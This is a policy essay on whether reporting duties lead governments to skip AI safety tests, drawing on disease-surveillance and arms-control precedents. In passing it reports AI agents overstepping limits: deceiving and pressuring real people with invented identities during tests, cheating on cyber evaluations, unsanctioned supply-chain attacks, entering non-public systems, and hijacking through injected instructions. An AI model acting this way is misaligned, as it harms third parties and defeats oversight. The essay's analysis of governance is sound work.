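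Some American state governments, like farmers, held back from testing for bird flu. The US Department of Agriculture launched a national milk-testing programme in December 2024. Early the next year, Texas, Wisconsin and Idaho, all among the top five milk producers, had not joined. According to eDairyNews, the Texas agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, told a reporter that testing was unnecessary because the state had no active cases in commercial cattle or poultry. Without routine tests, though, Texas had limited evidence for that claim. Miller also said that the virus was "not a big deal", which suggests that Texas held back out of indifference as much as fear.

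By contrast, Washington State ran more than 7,000 surveillance tests over two years, all negative, before finding the virus on two dairy farms in October 2026. It announced the discovery and quarantined both farms, according to Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026).

By then, federal rules rewarded states for looking. A state whose surveillance earned it "Unaffected" status could send milking cows across state lines without testing them, and 41 states had that status by October 2026, according to the United States Animal Health Association's *2026 Resolution 23* (2026). Clean results were therefore valuable to states, as they were to the firms in the disclosure models. Losing the status penalized a state for a finding, but a state that never tested wouldn't have earned the status.

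The same resolution shows how a duty to test can produce a weak test. Cattle from states without that status can qualify to travel if samples from up to 30 animals in a shipment are negative. In May 2026, sampled cattle from Idaho tested negative, but others in the same shipments were infected and carried the virus to herds in Texas and Utah. The association wants two tests of the whole herd's milk instead, because these are better at catching an early infection. Its account doesn't suggest that anyone chose the weaker test to avoid bad news. Officials wrote the original rule when they knew little about the disease in cattle.

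### What candour cost Peru

Peru's experience shows why a government might fear reporting a disease. When cholera broke out there in 1991, the government promptly reported it, and the country suffered heavy economic losses. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) cites Peru as a country that reported an outbreak to protect its reputation as a reliable partner (though it misdates the episode to the late 1990s). The council adds that medical aid is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the trade and travel a country loses.

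We can learn less from Peru's candour about whether penalties stop governments from looking. Cholera makes people so ill that a large epidemic fills hospitals whether or not anyone runs a surveillance programme. Peru could hardly have remained ignorant of the epidemic, though it could have delayed or disguised its report.

Other governments disguised outbreaks or delayed declaring them. Indian officials recorded an outbreak of cholera as gastroenteritis. Indonesia unofficially detected bird flu in August 2003 but declared it only in January 2004, the same month as Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia. The council considers it very unlikely that the virus reached all five countries at once. It blames the late reporting on poor laboratories and on political pressure from industries that had just lost heavily to SARS. Officials who already knew of an outbreak were concealing it, even though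 international health rules required countries to report certain outbreaks.

### How strong is each case?

No case here shows a national government giving up a whole testing programme solely to avoid the results. The table ranks the cases from strongest to weakest as evidence of strategic ignorance.

| Case | Strength as evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers, 2024 | Fairly strong, but for farmers only | Some admitted the motive, though cost and distrust also mattered |
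| Extra tests on one cow, 2004 | Moderate to strong | The department's own scientists wanted cheap, feasible tests, but officials could cite an accepted standard |
| Tanzania, 2020 | Moderate | It cut testing and cancelled joint searches, but may have kept its own figures |
| US states outside the milk programme, early 2025 | Weak to moderate | They could have tested, but may not have cared |
| Creekstone Farms, 2004 | Weak | The department blocked uninformative tests while expanding useful ones |
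| African meningitis reports, 1988–1995 | Weak on looking, stronger on reporting | The data don't show who searched |
| Cut in BSE testing, 2006 | Very weak | Two years of testing had found little disease |

The ranking probably understates how often governments avoid findings, because successful avoidance leaves little trace. The public learned of the cow's infection only because an inspector general overrode the officials who had declined to test the animal again. If she had accepted their decision, the record would show that the cow tested negative and that the department followed its own rules.

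## Do governments skip AI safety tests for this reason today?

No public evidence shows that a government has declined to test an AI model for fear of what it might find. Britain tests models extensively and publishes many unfavorable results, and the United States expanded its testing in 2026. But a government has the most to lose from a bad result when companies in its own country built the model. For frontier models, those governments are the United States and China, and outsiders can see much less of their testing than of Britain's.

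### What would count as evidence

A government that avoids test results should still leave some evidence, such as a selective gap, where a state that is able to test skips only the tests whose results would cause it trouble. Every institute has gaps in its testing, so a gap alone proves little. It becomes suspicious if the missing test is about as cheap and easy as the ones the state does run, but its result would cause far more trouble.

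Officials might also record that they decided against a test because the result could become public. Such records are seldom disclosed unless someone with legal powers looks for them, as the inspector general did in the mad cow case.

Finally, governments might run fewer tests once they have to report the results. This evidence would be most convincing if they had to report only some kinds of result and only the tests that produce them became rarer, since a budget cut could also explain a general fall in testing.

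### The United States

Two parts of the American government test frontier models. CAISI, the civilian centre, works under voluntary agreements with developers. It appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name used in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). The executive order of June 2026 added a classified process led by the NSA.

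The order, published in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask the government whether its model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or models that escape human control. This gap is hardly a sign that officials wanted to avoid awkward answers. If they had, they would have left out cyber capabilities first, since that was the danger causing the government the most trouble at the time. The order also doesn't stop CAISI or any other agency from testing for other dangers.

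An adverse finding about a model can have large consequences. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration barred everyone except American nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the administration's decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it perform cyber tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other released models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again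 on 1 July.

In this case the government acted on bad news instead of avoiding it. But the episode may have given officials more reason to avoid the next bad result, because an official who learns of a similar flaw in another American model will have to restrict that model too or explain why not.

OpenAI also showed government officials what GPT-5.6 could do before releasing it and, at their request, launched it on 26 June for only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as evidence that the voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but if it is right, American developers can't easily refuse a test that the government wants to run, so the government couldn't plausibly blame a missing test on lack of access.

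Even so, the government may learn little about models that developers use only internally. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have not been enough, and calls for mandatory incident reporting and a clearer view of how companies use their models internally.

### Refusing to publish and refusing to test

The White House finalised its framework for early access in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) gives the group's side in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complaining that the administration has described the framework only in general terms and has not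 disclosed which companies take part or its legal basis.

The government then declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October, in which four agencies withheld all 30 records they had found (60 pages), including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". They claimed exemptions for classified information, material that another law protects, and privileged internal documents.

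This is a refusal to publish. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text and legal basis, the list of trusted partners, and the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse. It didn't ask for test results, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone turned down a test. The secrecy still makes strategic ignorance harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell which tests the framework leaves out.

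The Freedom of Information Act resembles a duty to report what is known, because agencies must release records they hold but don't have to create new ones. It could therefore discourage officials from testing. But an agency that can classify a result has little reason to worry about a request for it, and the June order makes the process classified from the start. For State A, classification would be like a lower chance of a leak, which makes secret testing more attractive than not testing.

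The government treats Chinese models differently. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of them, while under the June order agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The American institute has previously published both good and bad results for American models, including joint evaluations with AISI of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A government might well adopt today's rules to conceal embarrassing results, or to keep attackers from learning which models to use.

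### Britain

AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with dangerous biology and chemistry. It also tests how they behave on their own, how well their safeguards hold and how they influence people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). This list doesn't obviously omit any of the main dangers that governments discuss.

Many of the results published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are unflattering to developers. By December 2025, its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, although the time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September,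 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

AISI has also made weak tests easier to recognise. Testers usually limit how much computing power an agent may use, and AISI showed that raising the limit changes the measured capability. A government that announced a reassuring score would now have to expect questions about its limit.

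Britain's openness is only a partial test of the theory, because most of these findings concern American models. Other governments have little reason to penalize Britain for discovering that an American product is dangerous, but developers could still do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. This gives AISI a reason to avoid tests that would embarrass a developer, yet it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra. But it may have dropped other tests or withheld other results, which a list of publications can't show.

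The incident in AISI's own testing in July 2026 is better evidence, because the bad news was about the institute itself. AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. It found that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

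At least one of the people targeted became suspicious without AISI's help. But the agent had used false names, so outsiders could not easily have traced it to a British government institute. AISI notified the software platform GitHub, contacted others who were affected, and published an account in which it admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of giving agents internet access.

Testing fell after this finding because AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, saying the tests themselves were dangerous. By 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery, it had tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring, which allowed it to resume most of its testing (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). A government trying to avoid findings would probably have let the pause continue quietly.

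### China and the European Union

China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment of public-facing services that could sway public opinion. The rules focus heavily on illegal content. Outsiders know far less about whether Chinese agencies test models' ability to attack computer networks, or what any such tests have found. The lack of published results could mean that officials are avoiding the question, testing in secret, or more worried about what chatbots say than about their use in hacking.

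The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission run its own evaluations. Unlike AISI, the Commission doesn't appear to publish results regularly, so outsiders can't easily judge how much it uses this power.

The EU has at least tried to get access to a dangerous model. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the American directive took that access away days later. European officials may have wanted the model mainly to find flaws in their own systems, but doing so would also have taught them what it could do. LawAI reports that Germany has set up an AI Security Institute.

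No treaty yet requires these governments to report AI test results to one another, so no one has been able to see whether such a requirement reduces testing.

| | Omits only tests with costly answers | Records give exposure as the reason | Testing fell after a reporting duty began |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No sign: it tests for the danger that has caused it the most trouble | None public, but it is withholding its framework | No such duty |
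| Britain | No sign: it covers the main dangers | None public | No such duty; a pause in testing had another cause and has largely ended |
| China | Unknown | None public | No such duty |
| European Union | No sign, though little is public | None public | No such duty between governments |

None of the four shows any of the signs. This is fairly good evidence that the British government isn't avoiding results, but almost no evidence either way about China, because a selective gap there would be invisible from abroad. The evidence about the United States is somewhere in between. The order, the agreements with developers, the restrictions in June and the NSA deputy director's wish for access to every model all show that the government wants information about cyber capabilities. They are little evidence of whether it wants information about dangers that the order leaves out.

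### Other reasons a government might not test

Most governments that don't test have no means to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in only 10 other countries, including France and Japan. Lack of money is a weaker excuse for a rich country. AISI could afford to run a single challenge 122 times, and it has recruited leading specialists despite paying less than private companies.

Lack of access is a better explanation for why many countries with skilled testers skip tests, because the leading developers are American and the US government can cut off foreign access. Chatham House warns that such restrictions reach allies and foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The interruption in June was short, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that nobody outside the administration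 knows whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

A government can also choose not to have access to models. Britain has run AISI for three years without giving it a right to demand access, and AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The British government could one day use this lack of access as an excuse for not having tested a model. But that seems unlikely to be its motive, since it built such an active institute.

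Competition is harder to separate from strategic ignorance. Suppose ministers skip a test because running it would delay a release by a month and let a foreign rival catch up. They are avoiding the delay rather than the result. If they skip it because a bad result would force them to delay the release, they are avoiding the result, which is strategic ignorance. The two decisions may look identical from outside. According to Chatham House, the White House reportedly cut the access period in its June order from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. A shorter period reduces the delay from testing, but it also gives testers less time to find a problem that would delay the release further.

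Disbelief in the danger probably explains much of what the American government did before 2026. The administration generally favoured deregulation and had promised to remove burdens on developers. It moved towards testing and control after Anthropic revealed in April what Mythos could do. That shift fits disbelief better than avoidance, because a government that had been avoiding bad news would have had more reason to look away once the danger became credible.

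Secret testing could explain the remaining silence in the United States, where the order sets up a classified process, and perhaps in China. If so, these governments would be concealing test results rather than avoiding them, which is not strategic ignorance.

### When another country runs the test

A government that would rather not know how safe its own country's models are can't always stop others from testing them. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Agents based on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely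 as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

Those results were now public, regardless of what Chinese officials had chosen to learn about these models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it behind the leading American models in cyber capability.

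These tests are easiest when a developer publishes a model's files, because foreign testers can run their own copy without asking anyone. AISI found that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber ability as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Foreign governments can therefore estimate a closed model's abilities within about half a year by testing an open model of similar strength. They won't learn how well the closed model's safeguards work or how it tends to behave.

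State A has more reason to test its model if a foreign institute might test it too. Suppose a foreign institute has a probability g of testing the model after release and publishing the result. A bad result brings State A the full penalty of 100 and a good one clears it, but State A learns the result too late to protect its networks. If State A doesn't test, its expected loss is then 5 × (1 − g) + 20 × g, or 5 + 15g. If it tests and obeys a duty to report, its expected loss is still 9. State A therefore tests once g exceeds 4/15, or about 27 percent.

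If State A were certain to receive a foreign warning, and that warning came early enough to be as useful as its own, not testing would bring −8, slightly better than the −9 from testing. State A would save the cost of the test and rely on the foreign warning instead.

Results from a rival are also easy to dismiss. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates" and to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that CAISI had chosen tests on which American models do well. Working jointly with Britain, as CAISI did on Kimi K3, helps a little, but Britain is a close American ally.

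### Military models

Foreign testers can't access a model that a state builds or adapts for its own armed forces and never releases. The American framework for early access doesn't obviously cover such a model either, because it is designed for developers who plan to give their models to other users.

Governments seem unlikely to be ignorant of what these models can do. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House, and an agency that attacks networks with a model soon learns how capable it is. It could more easily stay ignorant of what the model tends to do without being told to. AISI's agents acted against real people when they had internet access and no filters, and a military might run its own agents under similar conditions. Testing for such behaviour could produce a result that delays a valuable weapon or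 alarms an ally.

Outside pressure to run that test is also weak. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which makes it harder for a supplier to require tests as a condition of use. Other governments might not learn that a military had never tested a model until the model did something its operators didn't intend.

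## Would an AI treaty's reporting duties lead states to stop testing?

A treaty is most likely to make states test less if it requires them to report any test results they have but doesn't require them to run tests. States would have less reason to stay ignorant if the treaty required them to run specified tests, report serious incidents or admit outside testers, although a determined government could evade each of these duties. No agreement in force yet requires states to report AI safety results to one another.

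### What governments have agreed so far

The nearest thing to an AI treaty is a framework convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation, adopted in May 2024. States that join must take measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". Each state must report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. A government could meet this duty by describing its testing law without disclosing any test results.

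The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. If State A's intelligence agency tested a new model's cyber capabilities before release, the convention probably wouldn't cover the test. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it, out of 21 signatories that include the United States but not China, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

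The United States and China have agreed on something closer to a reporting arrangement. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi decided to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to alert each other to serious incidents, though their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would help both countries test, but neither would have to disclose its test results.

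EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the incident channel don't specify which incidents count, who would staff it, or what either side should do after an alert. An earlier U.S.-China dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

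### What the proposals would require

Most of the detailed proposals aim to limit AI development rather than to share test results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an annotated draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. It describes its numerical thresholds as best guesses and suggests that the treaty itself might leave out such details, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact between the two countries that would not require trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

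When a treaty restricts AI development in response to a warning sign, its effect on testing depends on what counts as a warning sign. If the sign is that a developer has used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, a state gains nothing by skipping a safety test, because the restrictions apply whatever the test would show. If the sign is a test result, a state can avoid the restrictions by not running the test.

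Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have mostly asked how states can check each other's compliance, not whether states would avoid testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could detect each other's covert violations, and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on hiding them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. Inspectors can search for a secret data centre, but a test that nobody ran leaves nothing to find, and skipping it is a violation only if the treaty required the test.

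### Reporting the results a state already has

If a treaty requires states to report what they know, State A does best not to test, as the earlier calculation showed. It could also learn a good deal and still technically comply without reporting it, for example by counting only final, signed reports as "results", or by leaving the findings with the developer and never asking for a copy. Other governments could check very little, because they couldn't tell a true report of "none" from a false one unless a result leaked.

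The closest existing model is the system of declarations under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987, members have been expected to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They declare high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks that seem to depart from the normal pattern. A member with nothing to declare can tick a box saying so, and a country with poor disease surveillance can tick it truthfully because it will notice few unusual outbreaks.

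Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention's declaration system has been poor. Until about 2020, fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in any given year, and those that didn't suffered no penalty. In 1992, Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had secretly run a huge offensive weapons programme while taking part in the exchange. The system's known failures are therefore missing and false declarations, rather than governments avoiding information they would have to declare. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a government can hardly avoid knowing about its own weapons laboratories but can easily avoid learning how a private company's model would perform on a cyber range.

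A small change in the wording would make a state's silence more informative. A treaty could require each member to list which standard tests it had and had not run on every frontier model released by a company in its territory. State A could still decline to test, but it would have to declare that it had not run the test despite having an institute, a copy of the model and a suitable cyber range.

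### Running set tests and reporting the results

If the treaty obliges State A to run a particular test and report the result, honest compliance still brings −9. Not testing brings −5, plus any penalty other governments impose for the breach. State A therefore tests if it expects that penalty to be worse than −4. Other governments can see that a report is missing, so they don't need spies or leaks to detect the breach. They would also find it easier to justify a penalty for breaking a treaty than for a silence the treaty allowed.

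A duty to test may reward a poor test. Suppose the treaty lets State A choose its own method, and it chooses a quiz that catches one dangerous model in ten. Running the quiz lowers State A's payoff by 1, early warning raises it by 1.2 on average, and the expected penalty lowers it by 2. If other governments accept a clean result from the quiz as proof of safety, State A gets −1.8. That is much better than −9 and also better than the −5 it would get from not testing, so it would run the quiz even without a duty to test.

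A treaty could prevent this by specifying the test in detail, but then states might test only what it specified. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it could require disclosure without any loss of information, but real regulators know too little to do that. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. Bicycles change slowly, so a rule about their brakes can stay useful for decades, but AISI's experience with two versions of Mythos Preview suggests that an AI test written into a treaty could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

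Developers who knew a test's contents could also train a model to pass it. Keeping the test secret from them would help, but rival governments might not trust the same people to write it and keep it secure.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members both to assess safety and to report. Members must ensure that "comprehensive and systematic safety assessments" take place before anyone builds or starts up a nuclear power plant, and throughout its life. Before each review meeting, normally held every three years, a member must submit "a report on the measures it has taken" to carry out its obligations. The other members read the report, send written questions and discuss it at the meeting. The discussions are confidential, and the convention sets no penalty for a poor report.

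Members that run power reactors generally report, and they haven't stopped assessing their reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, 17 European countries went further and put their plants through common "stress tests", which experts from other countries reviewed. The reviewers recommended improvements at nearly every plant, and the countries published the results.

Nuclear safety is a favourable case, though. A government that licenses reactors has to assess them for its own purposes, and a meltdown would harm its own people first. Countries also report on the measures they have taken, so officials can describe a sound procedure without dwelling on what it revealed. And the convention covers only civilian power plants on land, not reactors in warships, just as an AI treaty might leave out military models.

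### Reporting serious incidents

A duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong, so a state can't avoid it by skipping a safety test. The duty can even encourage testing. Suppose half of dangerous models cause a serious incident after release, and State A must then report it and suffer the penalty of 100 instead of the usual 5 for silence. If the model has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, the duty raises State A's expected penalty for an untested release by 9.5. If a private test would let State A prevent the incident, and the treaty doesn't require it to report test results, testing becomes more attractive by the same amount.

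A duty to report incidents works only if someone notices the incident and traces it to the model. If investigators traced one incident in five, the extra incentive would shrink to 1.9. State A would then have a reason to monitor its models poorly, to describe an AI-assisted attack as the work of an ordinary criminal, or to spend a long time deciding whether an event was "serious". An incident duty mainly discourages monitoring after release, whereas a duty to report what is known discourages testing before release.

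The definition of an incident matters more for AI than for most technologies, because some of the worst incidents so far have happened during tests. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If State A had to report such accidents, and its test had a 5 percent chance of causing one, the duty would lower its expected payoff from testing by nearly 5. That might lead State A to drop the riskiest tests, as a lawsuit might lead a developer to do. And if "serious incident" included discovering a dangerous ability in a test, the incident duty would become a duty to report what is known, which would reward State A in the same way for not testing.

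*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to disease, and the law on outbreaks is the most developed example of a duty to report incidents. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a state to notify the WHO "within 24 hours of assessment" of any event that may be an international public health emergency. The 24 hours start when officials assess the event, so on its own this rule would give a state a reason not to assess it.

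Other articles of the regulations are meant to close that gap. Each state must develop "the capacity to detect, assess, notify and report events". The WHO may act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and when it questions a state, the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate and the case is serious, the WHO may share what it has heard with other countries.

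The regulations also replaced a fixed list of diseases, which was similar to a fixed list of tests. The previous version required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not require China to report SARS when the disease appeared there in late 2002.

States have been slow to build the capacity to detect outbreaks. The original deadline was 2012, but two years later only about a third of the members said they had met the standard. Many were too poor to comply, so the shortfall is weak evidence of strategic ignorance. It does show that a duty to look for problems can go unmet for years, and that a state with something to hide can pass for one that lacks the means. States also largely score themselves, although many have invited outside experts to check.

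Outsiders sometimes discover an incident before its source reports it. In April 1986, alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Within months, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that could affect them. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source. The convention may not have applied, because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, but neighbours still couldn't get Russia to admit responsibility despite their measurements. An AI-assisted attack leaves no chemical trace, so its victims would usually have weaker evidence.

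### Giving outside testers access

If a treaty requires State A to admit outside testers, it can't avoid the penalty by declining to test, because the outsiders can find the problem themselves. The same would be true if a foreign institute were certain to test the model. If the outsiders' result would arrive too late to protect State A's networks, it does better to run its own test first.

When outsiders run the tests, State A is tempted to refuse them access instead of declining to test. If their warning would come in time to help, State A's payoff from admitting them is −8, the same as from a timely foreign warning. Its payoff from refusing them is −5, minus any penalty for the refusal. State A therefore lets them in only if the penalty is greater than 3. It could also delay the visit until after the release, allow too little time for testing, or supply a version of the model with the most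 dangerous abilities trained out.

Other governments can see when testers are refused access, so the duty to grant access is easier to check than any of the others. It would be harder to confirm that the testers had received the same model the developer was selling, and harder still to find out about a model that nobody had mentioned.

States also have honest reasons to refuse outside testing. Testers from a rival country might copy the model or keep a useful attack they find for their own intelligence agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. No member used that power in the treaty's first 25 years, though several accused others of violations. A right of access may therefore do little unless governments use it routinely, so that a request doesn't look like an accusation.

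| Duty | Does it reward not looking? | Easiest way round it | What another state can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report results already held | Yes | Have no results, or keep them out of official files | Almost nothing, unless a result leaks |
| Run set tests and report | Not if a missing report is costly, but it may reward weak tests | Choose a test that is likely to find nothing | Whether a report arrived, and which method it describes |
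| Report serious incidents | It rewards poor monitoring more than skipped tests | Fail to notice, or blame an ordinary criminal | Damage to its own systems, but often not the source |
| Admit outside testers | No | Refuse, delay or supply a weaker model | Whether State A refused, and the result if access was genuine |

### The argument that reporting causes ignorance

The case against a duty to report what is known has four premises:

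1. If a state tests a model, the result will come out.
2. Other governments will punish a bad result.
3. They will believe a state that says it hasn't tested, and treat it mildly.
4. The test has little value to the state apart from what others make of it.

If all four premises hold, a state does better not to test. They needn't hold completely, since State A still prefers not to test even though its test has some value and staying silent has some downside. But the conclusion weakens as each premise does, and several of the premises look doubtful for the governments that matter most.

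### Will results come out, and will others punish them?

A treaty brings test results to light only if states obey it or someone exposes those that don't. Governments with frontier models have many ways to keep a result secret, and the American government has withheld even the text of its testing framework. If State A expects to keep a bad result hidden, it can test and say nothing. The premise that results will come out fits best where the press, courts and legislature can get documents out of the government, and where ministers take treaties seriously.

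The second premise lacks direct evidence, because no government has yet reported an adverse AI result under a treaty. In 2026, after Anthropic revealed how well Mythos could attack software, the European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to it. Dangerous cyber capabilities are also useful, so foreign governments may respond to news of them by asking for a copy of the model. They would have less reason to want a model that attacks people without instructions or drops its safeguards easily. A state may therefore be more afraid to report how a model tends to behave than what it can do.

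A state is likely to use bad news about a rival's model against that rival. The day after the November summit ended, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A Chinese official who read this would expect little goodwill in return for a candid test report.

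But the United States had also tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week, without waiting for any report. If a rival imposes most of its restrictions anyway, a bad report adds few new ones, so between hostile states the difference between the penalties for reporting and for silence may be smaller than it first appears. The argument may apply better to countries on good terms, because a bad report could disrupt their trade, but friendly governments are also more likely to respond with help.

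### Will others accept that a state hasn't tested?

The third premise requires other governments to believe that a state is ignorant and to be lenient about it. A small country without a testing institute could easily convince them of its ignorance, but it probably has no frontier model to report on. The United States and China would find this much harder, because their intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to study any model that can break into networks, and few foreign officials would believe that they hadn't.

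The premise is most plausible for countries in between, such as France and South Korea, which have both AI developers and testing institutes. Their governments could say that they had not yet run a particular test, and others might well accept this. These countries also have extensive trade to lose, and parliaments and courts that could expose a broken promise. If reporting duties do cause strategic ignorance, it may appear in these countries before it appears in the United States or China.

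Leniency could also disappear as the stakes rise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a possible world in which countries hold back each other's most advanced AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This would be stable only if each country could see clearly into the others' projects. A state that offered no test results because it hadn't run any might then provoke the sabotage it feared. Governments that stay silent today don't face so severe a risk.

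### Won't developers and armed forces test anyway?

The usual objection is to the argument's fourth premise. A developer has to know what its model can do to sell it, and an army won't rely on a weapon it has never tried. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, note that regulations and companies' own commitments already base major release decisions on risk assessments. They also list risk thresholds and evaluations among what competitors may want to share, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

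This reply is strong when the tests measure capabilities. If learning that the model could break into networks were worth another 20 or more to State A's intelligence agency, State A would test even if it had to report the result. But an agency that wants to use a capability against other countries has good reason to hide it from them. State A may therefore keep testing but be tempted not to report what it finds.

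The reply is weaker for tests of what a model tends to do, which armed forces can more easily skip. A company wants to know whether its model deletes customers' files, because customers would complain. It has less commercial reason to find out whether the model would help a criminal who tried a thousand phrasings, or would behave differently when it could tell it wasn't being tested.

The reply also treats the developer's knowledge as if it were the government's. Suppose a company in State A has already run the cyber test and offers the government the result for free. If the treaty covers only results the government holds, State A declines the offer for the same reason it would refuse a free test. The officials who could warn State A's hospitals then don't learn of the danger, even though the company knows about it.

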